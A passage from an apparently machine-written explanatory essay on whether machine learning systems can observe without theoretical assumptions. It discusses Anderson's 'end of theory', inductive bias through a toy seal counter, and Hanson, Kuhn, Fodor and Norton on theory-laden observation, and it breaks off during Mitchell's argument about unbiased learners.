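# Can a Learning System Be a Theory-Neutral Scientific Observer?

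## What would a theory-neutral observer be?

A test of a scientific theory works best when the observations used do not already assume the theory is true. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when theoretical assumptions shape it, or when its meaning or use depends on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer. A doctor can treat its reading as evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain claims about thermometers are true, including that this kind of thermometer, used in this way, is roughly accurate. If those claims are false, the reading loses its value as evidence, even if the doctor has never thought about them. A theory-neutral observer's reports would not depend on theoretical assumptions in any of these ways, and scientists who disagreed about everything else could still agree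 on those reports. If the philosophers Norwood Russell Hanson and Thomas Kuhn were right, human beings are not theory-neutral observers.

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program works out its rules from data instead of following rules written by a person, as older programs did. Some scientists and technologists have suggested that such a program could pick out whatever patterns are in the data, which human observers cannot do because they bring an education and usually a favourite hypothesis to it.

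### The claim that data can do without theory

Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, made the boldest form of the claim in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that because a correlation may be a coincidence, scientists have had to propose models of how things work and test them, although every model is wrong to some degree. Anderson thought that petabytes of data (millions of gigabytes) had made this unnecessary. Researchers could drop the model, let statistical algorithms search for patterns, and accept correlation as enough: "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves."

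Anderson's evidence came mostly from Google, which ranked web pages by the statistics of the links pointing to them, with no account of why one page was better than another. His scientific example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from the ocean and later from the air, and found thousands of unknown species without learning what they looked like or how they lived. Venter knew each one only as a sequence unlike any other in the database. Both cases depend on more assumptions than Anderson suggested, though the assumptions are good ones. Ranking pages by links makes sense only if people tend to link to good pages, and an unfamiliar sequence counts as a new species only if DNA differs more between species than within them.

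Anderson also credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied saying it, called it silly, and reported that Anderson later explained the essay by saying "I was going for a reaction." Norvig did think that computers can now learn complicated models from data where people once had to derive simple ones by hand. But the result is still a model, and even a simple model makes assumptions. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 throws, the forecast of about 51% for the next throw assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no effect on coins.

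Scientists have mostly put the idea more cautiously. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, held a workshop on the subject in February 2019. The resulting note, *The AI revolution in scientific research*, describes the "traditional" method as a search for hidden patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". The philosopher Mel Andrews reads the passage as a sign that scientists picture machine learning as theory-free. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this picture the theory-free ideal and blames it for bad research. But the passage is weak evidence of what scientists believe, because it leads into a question about how researchers could build existing knowledge into the algorithm, such as what chemists know about protein folding when working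 out a protein's shape from images.

For *Speeding up to keep up*, Chubb, Cowling and Reed (2021) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. All of them studied the future of AI or its creative uses, and 17 were from the social sciences, arts and humanities. One social scientist said that researchers used to begin with a hypothesis and collect data to test it, whereas now "the data, so to say, dictates you what hypothesis you can find". Another interviewee expected machines to discover new theories in certain fields. Most had more modest uses in mind, such as searching the literature or spotting patterns in data sets too large for a person to go through.

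David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, make a more careful argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that current systems inherit a great deal of theory because these systems learn from human writing and human ratings. They suggest that such a system trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things, while one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Human ratings also limit what these systems can learn, because an expert who judges an idea before anyone has tried it will mark down a good idea that experts undervalue.

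Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, act in the world and learn from what happens. An agent's reward would come from a measurement, such as tensile strength for an agent looking for stronger materials or carbon dioxide levels for one working on global warming. They cite AlphaProof as evidence. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. They also cite AlphaZero, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Both systems succeeded in settings where the rules were fixed and results could be judged exactly, and Silver and Sutton themselves say that the earlier game-playing systems did not get from simulation to open-ended reality.

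Their promise is also narrower than Anderson's claim. Such an agent would begin with inherited assumptions and correct them by experiment, much as human science has done. In a footnote they grant that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience, but its experience includes people. Users would also help decide which measurements make up the reward, and anyone who picks carbon dioxide to measure progress against warming is already relying on climate science.

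The hope that a machine might remove the observer's judgement is much older than computers. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it through scientific atlases, the illustrated volumes that showed anatomists or botanists what a standard specimen looked like. Early atlas makers were proud of the judgement that went into choosing a typical or ideal example. In the later nineteenth century, their successors began to treat that judgement as a temptation, and "Let nature speak for itself" became a watchword, in almost the same words Anderson would later use about numbers. In 1878 the French physiologist E. J. Marey looked forward to graphs and mechanically drawn curves replacing language. Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. Its supporters thought it a merit that machines had no knowledge of theory. The camera became its emblem because it seemed to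 leave out human agency, Daston and Galison explain, even though many paintings resembled their subjects more closely than early photographs, which had no colour. The hope was often disappointed, since someone with a camera still had to decide which liver to photograph and from which side.

### How a learning system learns

A learning system is a program that sets its own internal parameters from data, together with the procedure that trains it. One project in the 2019 workshop note, for example, concerns counting Antarctic seals. Many species of these seals live only in the sea-ice zone, which is very hard to survey. Satellite images are now sharp enough to show the animals, but counting them by eye is slow, and analysts get very different totals. The Royal Society and The Alan Turing Institute suggest that machine learning could produce quick, consistent counts with a known error.

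Suppose a toy version of such a counter has picked out every smudge on the ice and measured its length in metres and its darkness from 0 for white to 1 for black. It multiplies the length by a number *a* and the darkness by a number *b*, adds the results, and subtracts a number *c*. If the total is above zero, it counts the smudge as a seal. Analysts label a few thousand smudges as seals or as something else, and training automatically adjusts the parameters *a*, *b* and *c* until the counter's answers match the labels.

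If *a* and *b* both start at 1 and *c* at 3, a smudge 2 metres long with a darkness of 0.5 gets a total of 2 + 0.5 − 3, or −0.5, so the program rejects it. But the analysts had labelled it a seal, so the training procedure adds a tenth of the length to *a* and a tenth of the darkness to *b*, and subtracts 0.1 from *c*. The parameters become 1.2, 1.05 and 2.9, the total for the same smudge rises to 0.025, and the program now counts it as a seal. After many passes through all the labelled smudges, few errors usually remain. Researchers then test the program on labelled images kept out of the training, since a rule that fits the old images may fail on new ones. Neural networks, the programs behind most recent AI, learn in broadly this way, but they can work directly from the pixels and may have billions of parameters.

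This procedure depends on choices that the images don't determine. One is the hypothesis class, the set of possible answers from which a learner chooses. In the toy counter, it contains all rules of the form just described and no others. On a graph of length against darkness, each of those rules is a straight line with seals on one side. The rule "seals are between one and three metres long" needs two lines, so the program cannot learn it, however many images the analysts label. If *a* is positive after training, a shadow ten metres long will score higher than any real seal of the same darkness.

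A richer hypothesis class removes that obstacle but brings another. If every seal in the labelled images happened to be lying on clean ice, and every other smudge in them was too short or too pale to pass for a seal, a neural network could learn either that a seal is a dark shape about two metres long or that it is such a shape on clean ice. Both rules match every label, but they give different answers for a seal on dirty ice, and the labels can't settle which is right. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation to another when both fit the data equally well. It can come from the network's layout, the training procedure, or the parameters' starting values.

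Starting from random values does not remove a learning system's preconceptions. Norvig retells an old story from AI laboratories in which the student Sussman wires a neural network at random so that it will have no preconceptions about how to play tic-tac-toe. His teacher, Marvin Minsky, shuts his eyes. Sussman asks why, and Minsky answers, "So that the room will be empty." In Norvig's reading, the random network still has preconceptions, but nobody knows what they are.

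A prior is an inductive bias written as probabilities that the learner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. Suppose a smudge in an image has a shape that is twenty times as common among seals as among other smudges. If a program assumes beforehand that one smudge in ten is a seal, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by twenty, as probability theory requires, gives 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%. If another program assumes one in a hundred, the odds go from 1 to 99 up to 20 to 99, or about 17%, so the first program counts the smudge as a seal and the second does not.

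### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who disagree about whether machine learning is theory-neutral do not always mean the same thing by the term. In the strongest sense, a theory-neutral system would go from data to conclusions without any assumptions, and so without a hypothesis class, inductive bias or prior. Anderson seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that scientists could analyse data "without hypotheses about what it might show". The toy seal counter is far from neutral in this sense, since somebody decided that length and darkness were worth measuring and assumed that future images would resemble the labelled ones. Whether a cleverer system could be neutral in this sense is partly a mathematical question. The no-free-lunch theorems bear directly on it, since they show that no rule for drawing conclusions from data does well in every possible situation.

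Freedom from domain theory is a weaker requirement. Domain theory is knowledge of the science in question, such as physics or biology, as distinct from general assumptions about data. A neural network for counting seals might assume that neighbouring pixels tend to belong to the same object, which is true of photographs of almost anything, but contain no zoology beyond what the analysts put into the labels. Andrews quotes the philosopher Mieke Boon, who wrote in 2020 that nobody needs to feed a theory, mechanism or law into the learning process. Andrews thinks this overlooks how much theory people supply when they frame the problem, gather the data and design the model. The dispute depends on how one counts such contributions, since even the label "seal" contains a little biology.

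Neutrality between rival theories is a different demand, because it concerns a particular disagreement. An observation is neutral in this sense if it does not presuppose any of the theories that scientists are using it to compare. Andrews separates a sensible principle of this sort, that research should not beg the question, from the theory-free ideal that grew out of it.

The seal counter can meet this demand while failing the strongest one. Suppose one ecologist thinks seals gather near the edge of the ice, close to their food, and another thinks they gather deep in the pack, away from predators. The counter relies on many assumptions, including some about how long and how dark a seal is, but both ecologists accept them all, and none concerns where seals live. If the counter's error rate is the same in both places, its totals could count against either view, and neither ecologist could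 fairly call it biased toward the other's.

The program would lose this neutrality if someone, hoping to improve its accuracy, gave it a prior of one in ten for smudges near the ice edge and one in a hundred for smudges deep in the pack, on the grounds that seals prefer the edge. By the arithmetic above, the same smudge would then count as a seal near the edge and as a shadow deep in the pack. The map would show seals crowding the edge, partly because of the prior. Bias can also come from the labelled examples. If most of the labelled seals came from the edge, where open water is often in the frame, a network working from raw pixels might learn to treat water as a sign of a seal. Its counts would then favour one of the two ecologists, even though its designers had given it no theory of where seals live.

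Neutrality in one dispute does not guarantee neutrality in another. A counter that detects only dark shapes may be fair on the question of edge against pack, but it is useless for finding out whether surveys miss pups with pale coats, because it would never count one. The following sections test each of these senses of neutrality, beginning with Hanson and Kuhn's argument about human observers.

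## Does observation depend on theory, as Hanson and Kuhn argued?

Norwood Russell Hanson brought the term "theory-laden" into philosophy in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), and Thomas Kuhn gave the idea a wider audience in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). People who cite them often conflate three claims that need separate arguments. The first is that people with different beliefs may see different things when they look at the same object. The second is that scientists may lack a neutral language for reporting what they see. The third is that an instrument's readings may depend on theory even when nobody is looking at them. Only the first requires an observer with a mind, so it matters for machine learning which claims are true.

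### Do beliefs change what people see?

In Hanson's best-known example, two astronomers watch the sun come up. Tycho Brahe believed that the sun circles a stationary earth, and Johannes Kepler believed that the earth spins while it circles the sun. Hanson asked whether they see the same thing at dawn. He thought that in one sense they do, since the same light reaches their eyes and each could sketch the same yellow-white disc. But Tycho sees the sun beginning its daily trip around the earth, and Kepler sees the earth turning him back into the light of a nearby star.

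Hanson denied that the two men see the same thing and merely interpret it differently, because he did not think that people first take in a pattern of colours and then add an interpretation. Rosenhagen (2019) reconstructs his reasoning in *Norwood Russell Hanson's Account of Experience*. What a person sees can count for or against a belief only if the person sees it as something, such as the sun or an X-ray tube. To see an object as an X-ray tube is partly to see that it would smash if dropped, and a physicist sees much more than that. A person with no beliefs about such objects would experience shapes and colours, but the experience could not count for or against any belief. Hanson borrowed an illustration from the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in which an untrained visitor to a laboratory may have the same shapes and colours in view as the physicist but cannot organise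 them in the same way.

On this account theory enters observation through concepts, but Rosenhagen notes that a person can see a rose garden as a rose garden without a theory of rose gardens. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, thinks the puzzle about Tycho and Kepler comes from using "see" in two senses, one for the light that stimulates the eye and one for what the viewer makes of it. If two people look at a house and only one recognises it as a childhood home, they can still agree about the house. Tycho and Kepler could likewise have agreed on when the sun's disc cleared the horizon, and that observation could have contradicted a prediction made by either of them.

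Kuhn drew the more disturbing conclusion that what scientists see depends partly on their paradigm, his word for the theories, standard examples and methods that a scientific community shares. He compared a change of paradigm to the switch in how a viewer sees the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit although the image on the retina stays the same. The viewer does not reason step by step from the duck to the rabbit, and Kuhn held that scientists likewise cannot move step by step from one paradigm to another through logic and neutral experience.

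Kuhn cited an experiment with playing cards as laboratory evidence. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five cards each through a tachistoscope, a device that displays pictures very briefly. Between one and four of the cards were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice running. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognise about one trick card in ten after a full second.

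Of the 28 students, 27 at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, for example by calling a red six of spades an ordinary six of spades or a six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times. Half described the red spades and clubs as an in-between colour such as purple or brown. Sixteen lost confidence altogether, and one of them was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

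These answers leave open whether the students saw a normal card or guessed one from a glimpse. Bruner and Postman couldn't get trick cards printed, so they used poster paint, and their red came out muddier than the red of real playing cards. Kempen, Hermans and colleagues repeated the experiment with properly printed colours and 28 new students in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception* (1969). They found the same misreadings and confusion, but no students reported in-between colours. Some of the earlier students who said "brown" may have been describing the paint, although Bruner and Postman had painted the normal red cards too and got fewer such answers to those.

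Kempen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how guessing can be mistaken for perception. Students first met nonsense syllables between 2 and 25 times each, then tried to recognise them in brief flashes. Those who named what they saw needed 26.7 milliseconds for syllables they had met twice and 11.1 for those they had met 25 times. Others had to say which of four flashes contained a given syllable, so a habit of guessing familiar syllables gave them no advantage. They needed about 7 milliseconds whether they had met the syllable twice or 25 times. Kempen and colleagues concluded that expectations change people's answers but not their perception. Their card experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because it kept the original method and so cannot separate a wrong answer from a wrong perception. Little later work is recorded. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*,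 an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. It quotes their finding that the results do not fit the idea that people resist incongruous cards.

Even if the students did see the trick cards as normal, their expectations changed quickly. A student whose first card was a trick card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, but a student who had already seen two or three needed only 84. Scientists can usually look at what they are studying for longer than that.

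The philosopher Jerry Fodor used another kind of perceptual mistake to argue that beliefs have little effect on seeing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the short strokes at their ends slant inwards on one and outwards on the other. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) accepts the textbook explanation that the visual system treats the figures as corners of solid objects, one jutting towards the viewer and the other receding, and allows for distance by making the "farther" line look longer. So seeing does involve inference from background assumptions, as Kuhn supposed. But the illusion persists even after the viewer measures the lines and knows they are equal. Fodor concluded that vision draws on a small, fixed stock of assumptions and has no access to most of what the person believes, including scientific theories. He called such a system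 encapsulated.

If Fodor was right that the theories people hold don't affect how things look to them, Tycho and Kepler could disagree about all of astronomy and still have the same visual experience at dawn. He did not extend this claim to beliefs, which draw on everything a person knows. People familiar with the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, don't believe that the lines are unequal, even though they look unequal. Fodor thought this helps explain why scientists often notice that the predictions of a theory they like have failed, which is hard to explain on Hanson's and Kuhn's views.

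Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that an assumption does not become neutral because everybody shares it. If all humans are born with the same prejudice, the result is "a universal dogmatism", and an alien with different wiring could call it into question. He also denied that vision is closed off from the rest of the mind. People can make the duck-rabbit flip at will. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down adjust within a week or so, and are briefly disoriented when they take the lenses off. Churchland granted that adopting a theory does not change perception overnight, and thought the change takes long practice, like the training that lets a musician hear the structure of a chord.

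Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, argued that people flip the duck-rabbit by looking at a different part of it, and that believing it is a duck does not help. Similarly, people can raise their heart rate at will, but they do it by exercising. He suggested that people adjust to inverting lenses through a mechanism that children need anyway, because they must relearn where to reach as their bodies grow. That would explain why subjects adapt poorly when others wheel them about and they cannot handle objects themselves. He saw no reason in any of this to think that learning physics changes how a sunset looks.

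Fodor admitted that nobody knew how far years of experience can reshape perception. His account of the Müller-Lyer illusion includes the finding that children, who have seen fewer edges and corners, are less susceptible to it than adults. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, use the same illusion to argue that experience over time affects the visual system.

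Much of the disagreement between Churchland and Fodor is over what "neutral" means. Churchland would call an observation neutral only if it rested on no general assumption that might be false, and Fodor's encapsulated vision plainly does rest on such assumptions. Fodor asked whether the assumptions favour one side in a dispute, and assumptions about how corners project onto the retina favour neither Tycho nor Kepler. Fodor's question is more useful for settling disputes between theories.

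The psychologists' evidence partly supports each of them. Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, agree with Fodor about the Müller-Lyer illusion but think theory can affect perception in other cases. It does so strongly only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or the judgement is difficult. In one experiment they describe, first-year students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall, and those who expected the iron ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had. But when a physicist reads a clear dial whose needle points to 10, a theory that predicts 3 is unlikely to make it look like 3.

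Early astronomers often worked with poor images. Galileo had already discovered moons around Jupiter when he first turned his telescope on Saturn, and he drew a large planet with a moon on each side. For the next 50 years other astronomers typically drew Saturn with moons or handles, and none drew a ring. Brewer and Lambert think the belief in moons distorted what the astronomers saw. The drawings don't show whether the belief changed their perception or only their guesses about a blur, but the mistake entered the record either way.

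In 1903 René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays. Observers looked for them by making delicate judgements by eye, such as whether a small electric spark had become more active. About 100 scientists published more than 300 papers on N-rays. Then the physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and disturbed the apparatus so that it could not have produced any, but the observers went on reporting them.

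James Chadwick later settled a similar dispute in the same way. Hans Pettersson's assistants had reported faint flashes on a screen, which they took as a sign that certain elements broke up under radioactive bombardment. Researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory had seen none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chadwick had the assistants watch the screen while he secretly switched between the normal set-up and one in which no particles could reach it. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Wood and Chadwick could expose these errors without having sharper eyesight than the observers because each tested them in a condition where there was nothing to see.

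### Is there a neutral language for observations?

Even when scientists see accurately, the words they use to report what happened may come from a theory. Paul Feyerabend argued in "Problems of Empiricism" (1965) that an observation sentence gets its meaning from the theories connected with it. "Mass", for example, means one thing in Newton's physics and another in Einstein's, because the two theories give it different properties. Feyerabend concluded that sufficiently different theories would not share any observation statements, so no experiment could decide between them. Kuhn also denied that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution had a neutral language that both used in the same way.

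Churchland illustrated the idea with an imaginary society in which everyone believes that objects contain a fluid called caloric, which is under high pressure in hot things. When they touch a simmering kettle, they immediately judge that it has a high caloric pressure, just as other people judge that it is hot. Their everyday observations presuppose a false theory. Fodor objected that the example concerns how people describe their experience, and that the kettle could still feel the same to everyone. He may be right, but scientists share descriptions of their experience rather than the experience itself, so those with different theories could still report the same kettle differently.

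Norton grants that nobody is likely to devise a language free of theory, but argues that science can do without one. To compare two theories, scientists need only a description that uses neither. They can find it by what he calls winding back. An observation comes at the end of a chain of physical events, which may run from a star through a telescope to a photographic plate and a table of figures. If the description of the last stage contains a disputed term, scientists can go back along the chain to a stage they can describe without it. The new description will also contain theoretical terms, but both sides will accept them.

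The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier had opposite theories of burning. Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, while Lavoisier came to believe that it uses up oxygen. Priestley had taught Lavoisier a way of testing a gas, in which the experimenter traps a sample in a tube over water, adds the gas now called nitric oxide, and notes the change in the water level. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston. Lavoisier later decided that it measured oxygen, but he still reported the same water levels as Priestley.

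Norton's main example is harder, because the competing theories disagree about light, space and time. In 1851 the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water. Light travels at a speed *c* in empty space and at *c*/*n* in still water, where *n* is the refractive index of water, about 4/3. Fizeau found that water flowing at a speed *v* in the same direction as the light adds only *v*(1 − 1/*n*²) to the light's speed, rather than the full *v* one might expect. With *n* at 4/3, the fraction in brackets is 7/16, so water flowing at 10 metres a second speeds the light up by about 4.4 metres a second.

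Fizeau explained this by the ether, an invisible medium that physicists of his time thought carried light. Augustin Fresnel had hypothesized that moving water drags the ether along at this fraction of its own speed. Einstein's special theory of relativity needs no ether and has a different rule for combining speeds. Speeds *u* and *v* in the same direction make (*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*/*c*²) instead of *u* + *v*. Substituting *c*/*n* for *u* gives (*c*/*n* + *v*)/(1 + *v*/*nc*). Since *v* is tiny compared with *c*, dividing by 1 + *v*/*nc* is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − *v*/*nc*. This gives *c*/*n* + *v* − *v*/*n*², plus a term far too small to measure, which is Fizeau's result.

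Fizeau's finding can be separated from the ether by describing how he got it. The refractive index comes from measuring how water bends light, and the speed of the water from the volume delivered in a given time. The speed of the light comes from a shift in interference fringes, the bright and dark bands that appear where two beams of light meet. None of these steps requires assuming the ether or relativity. "Speed" has different properties in Newton's physics and Einstein's, but at the speed of flowing water the difference is far too small to affect the measurement. Einstein could therefore use Fizeau's result in developing a theory that Fizeau never imagined, and Norton counts this as a refutation of Feyerabend.

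The Fizeau case refutes the claim that ether theorists and relativists could not share an observation. It does not show that the observation decided between them, since Fresnel's hypothesis and Einstein's rule for adding velocities both lead to Fizeau's formula. The description of the observation is also neutral only to a degree, because inferring the speed of light from a fringe shift assumes that light behaves as a wave. Both sides accepted that assumption, but someone who believed, like Newton, that light consists of particles could ask for a description of only the positions of the bands.

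Norton gives another case in which a shared description could have settled the matter. Dayton Miller reported in 1926 that he had detected the ether blowing past the earth. Supporters and critics agreed that he claimed to have seen a shift in the fringes that followed the earth's daily rotation, and that relativity ruled out any such shift. They disagreed about whether his result was correct. Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures in the apparatus had caused the shift.

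Norton adds that Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz, the leading ether theorist, never agreed but understood each other's theories very well. Churchland had already argued that misunderstanding is a side issue, because even a person who has mastered both theories needs neutral ground for choosing between them. Winding back can provide that ground, but not always.

Norton accepts that winding back fails when the records are missing, and a theory can determine which records people keep. Kuhn compared Galileo with a follower of Aristotle watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian, who thinks of the stone as held back from falling, would record its weight, how high it was raised and how long it took to come to rest. Galileo would record the length of the string, the angle and the time of each swing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a thought experiment, because there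 are no records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments. But if only the Aristotelian's notebook had survived, winding back could not reveal how long a swing took.

In other cases there is still a neutral stage, but it contains too little information. In 2015 the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory, picked up matching signals from a pair of merging black holes. The signals were gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Norton considers this a clear example of observation without human judgement, because a statistical analysis, not a person comparing two graphs, established that the signals matched. Anyone can go back to the two raw records, whether or not they accept Einstein's theory. But to work out the properties of the black holes, physicists have to fit models that apply general relativity to extreme conditions, where it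 has had little independent testing. Using the results as evidence for the same models would be circular.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by Elder (2023), describes two tests physicists use to address this. They subtract the fitted signal from the data and check whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. They also estimate the properties of the black holes separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and check whether the answers agree. General relativity could have failed either test. So a theory can help produce evidence that could still count against it, even where no neutral description would be adequate.

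### Do instruments depend on theory too?

The argument that a thermometer reading is evidence only if certain claims about thermometers are true does not rely on anything about human eyesight or language. Even a mercury thermometer gives only the height of a column, which someone has to convert into a temperature. More depends on the conversion when nobody could perceive the quantity being measured. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz wanted to know how fast a signal travels along a nerve, but the signal's travel time was too short for any human being to notice. He had an electric current move a needle, and calculated how long the current lasted by assuming that the needle moved in proportion to the time.

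Some philosophers thought that such methods fall short of observation. Bas van Fraassen counted Jupiter's moons as observable, because an astronaut could go and look at them, but not things that only a microscope reveals. Ian Hacking argued in 1981 that people see *with* a microscope, not *through* one. On that view a microscope is more like a tool than an extra eye, and whether it works matters more than whether using it counts as seeing. An anatomist who finds a dark spot in a microscope image has to decide whether the tissue or the stain produced it, and knowing about stains will help more than a definition of "observe". Feyerabend had doubts about a neutral language, but he suggested that scientists could test a theory as well against the output of suitable equipment as against what people perceive.

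The output still needs interpreting, for a reason Bogen and Woodward (1988) gave in *Saving the Phenomena*. They argued that a theory usually predicts phenomena, not sentences about observable things, as an older view of theory testing held. A phenomenon is a stable fact, such as that lead melts at about 327.5 degrees Celsius. The data are the individual readings, which scatter around that figure for reasons no theory of melting covers. When Bernard Katz recorded the electrical activity of nerve fibres, his figures varied with the placing of the electrodes, the decay of the nerve and the heavy tread of his teacher, A. V. Hill, on the stairs outside, so somebody had to decide which variations came from the nerve.

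Such decisions take statistics and a knowledge of the equipment, and often do not involve the theory under test. The danger comes when the expected answer guides the decision. In April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with oil droplets, wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop. When he found that it gave an odd value, he wrote "Won't work", and he never published the result or explained why. Millikan also assumed from the start that electric charge comes in equal units. As the philosopher James Woodward points out, this did not make the experiment worthless, since the measurements could still have shown that the assumption was wrong. A habit of dropping results that disagree with the theory would remove that possibility.

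Brewer and Lambert describe a version of this problem that can arise even if nobody discards data. Committees of physicists keep official values for physical constants, and these values have tended to cluster for a time, until one measurement differs sharply and a new cluster forms. Physicists call this "intellectual phase locking", and joke that experimenters keep looking for errors in the equipment until the answer roughly agrees with earlier ones. Each correction may be valid, but a scientist who looks for errors only when a result is surprising will be biased towards the accepted value.

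Scientists can also treat the human observer as one more instrument with errors to measure. Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, found that his assistant David Kinnebrook recorded stars crossing a line in the telescope 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than he did. Maskelyne dismissed him. The German astronomer Friedrich Bessel recognised in 1823 that even careful observers can differ by a constant amount. Later astronomers built a device with artificial stars whose true crossing times they knew, and used it to measure each observer's error. Eventually a photographic method replaced the observer.

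### What applies to a machine?

Hanson did not think that a camera could see. "Cameras, and eye-balls, are blind," he wrote, because seeing is an experience that people have. His argument about Tycho and Kepler therefore does not apply directly to a program that counts seals in satellite images and has no perceptual experience. The duck-rabbit and the trick cards are evidence about human vision, so they do not apply directly to such a program either.

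But Brewer and Lambert found that expectations matter most when the evidence is poor, and this pattern does not depend on having experiences. A seal-counting program with a strong prior will behave the same way. If a smudge is too blurred to distinguish from a shadow, the prior determines whether the program counts it, but if the image is sharp enough, the prior hardly matters. Only experiments can show whether today's AI models misread altered pictures the way Bruner and Postman's students misread cards.

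Fodor argued that scientists with different theories see the same things because human beings share a perceptual system. This argument is harder to apply to learning systems, because two systems trained on different images have no such common basis unless their designers arrange it. Churchland raised the possibility of an alien with different built-in assumptions, and Fodor dismissed the worry as "Merely Baroque". But a neural network trained on an unusual set of images is quite like Churchland's alien, and people now use neural networks to make scientific observations.

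The problem of language affects machines too, because people usually supply the categories in which a machine reports. Suppose Priestley had trained a program to estimate the phlogiston in a gas from photographs of his tubes. Lavoisier could not have accepted the estimates as they stood, even if they were consistent. But he could have measured the water levels in the photographs himself, or retrained the program to report them. Winding back in this way works on a learning system as it does on any other instrument, provided somebody has kept the images.

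As with a thermometer, a learning system's output is evidence only if certain claims about the system are true, for instance that the new images resemble those it learned from. An engineer can list most of these claims for a thermometer and check them one at a time, but for a neural network nobody may know what they are. If the seal counter has learned to treat open water as a sign of a seal, its counts depend on water being more common around seals than around shadows in the new images too, though no one decided to rely on this. The astronomers' method for slow observers is a partial remedy, because it measures an error without explaining it. Researchers can run the program on images with known counts and correct for the difference. The correction will be right for other images only if the program makes the same errors on them, which is one more assumption to check.

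## Can a system learn from data without any assumptions?

Researchers cannot easily avoid assuming that a seal counter errs in the same way on new images as on those used to check it. They could test this assumption on a second set of images, but they would then need to make the same assumption about a third. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that all reasoning from experience has this problem. Computer scientists have since proved theorems that apply part of his argument to learning systems, and these bear directly on Anderson's idea that numbers can speak for themselves.

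### Hume's problem and Goodman's colours

The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Hume's remark that even after seeing two things go together many times, people have "no reason to draw any inference" about things they have not experienced. Someone who expects bread to be nourishing tomorrow because it always has been assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this, since bread could turn poisonous overnight without contradiction. Experience can't prove it either, because the argument that the future will resemble the past since it always has assumes its own conclusion.

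In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty that remains even if Hume's assumption is true. He invented the colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Emeralds first dug up in 2051 will be green if they resemble past emeralds in being green, but blue if they resemble them in being grue. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that past experience cannot justify choosing one kind of resemblance over another.

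Whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. In English, "grue" means green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise, and "bleen" means blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word that needs a date. Any sensible person would still bet that future emeralds will be green. But the emeralds examined so far fit both descriptions, so the preference for "green" must come from something other than the emeralds.

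More ordinary data have the same problem. If a quantity measures 1, 2 and 4 on successive days, it may be doubling each day, and the next value would be 8, or its daily increase may be growing by one, and the next value would be 7.

### Why an unbiased learner cannot predict

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program with no inductive bias could never generalize beyond its examples. Such a program would start with every possible rule and reject only the rules that contradicted those examples.

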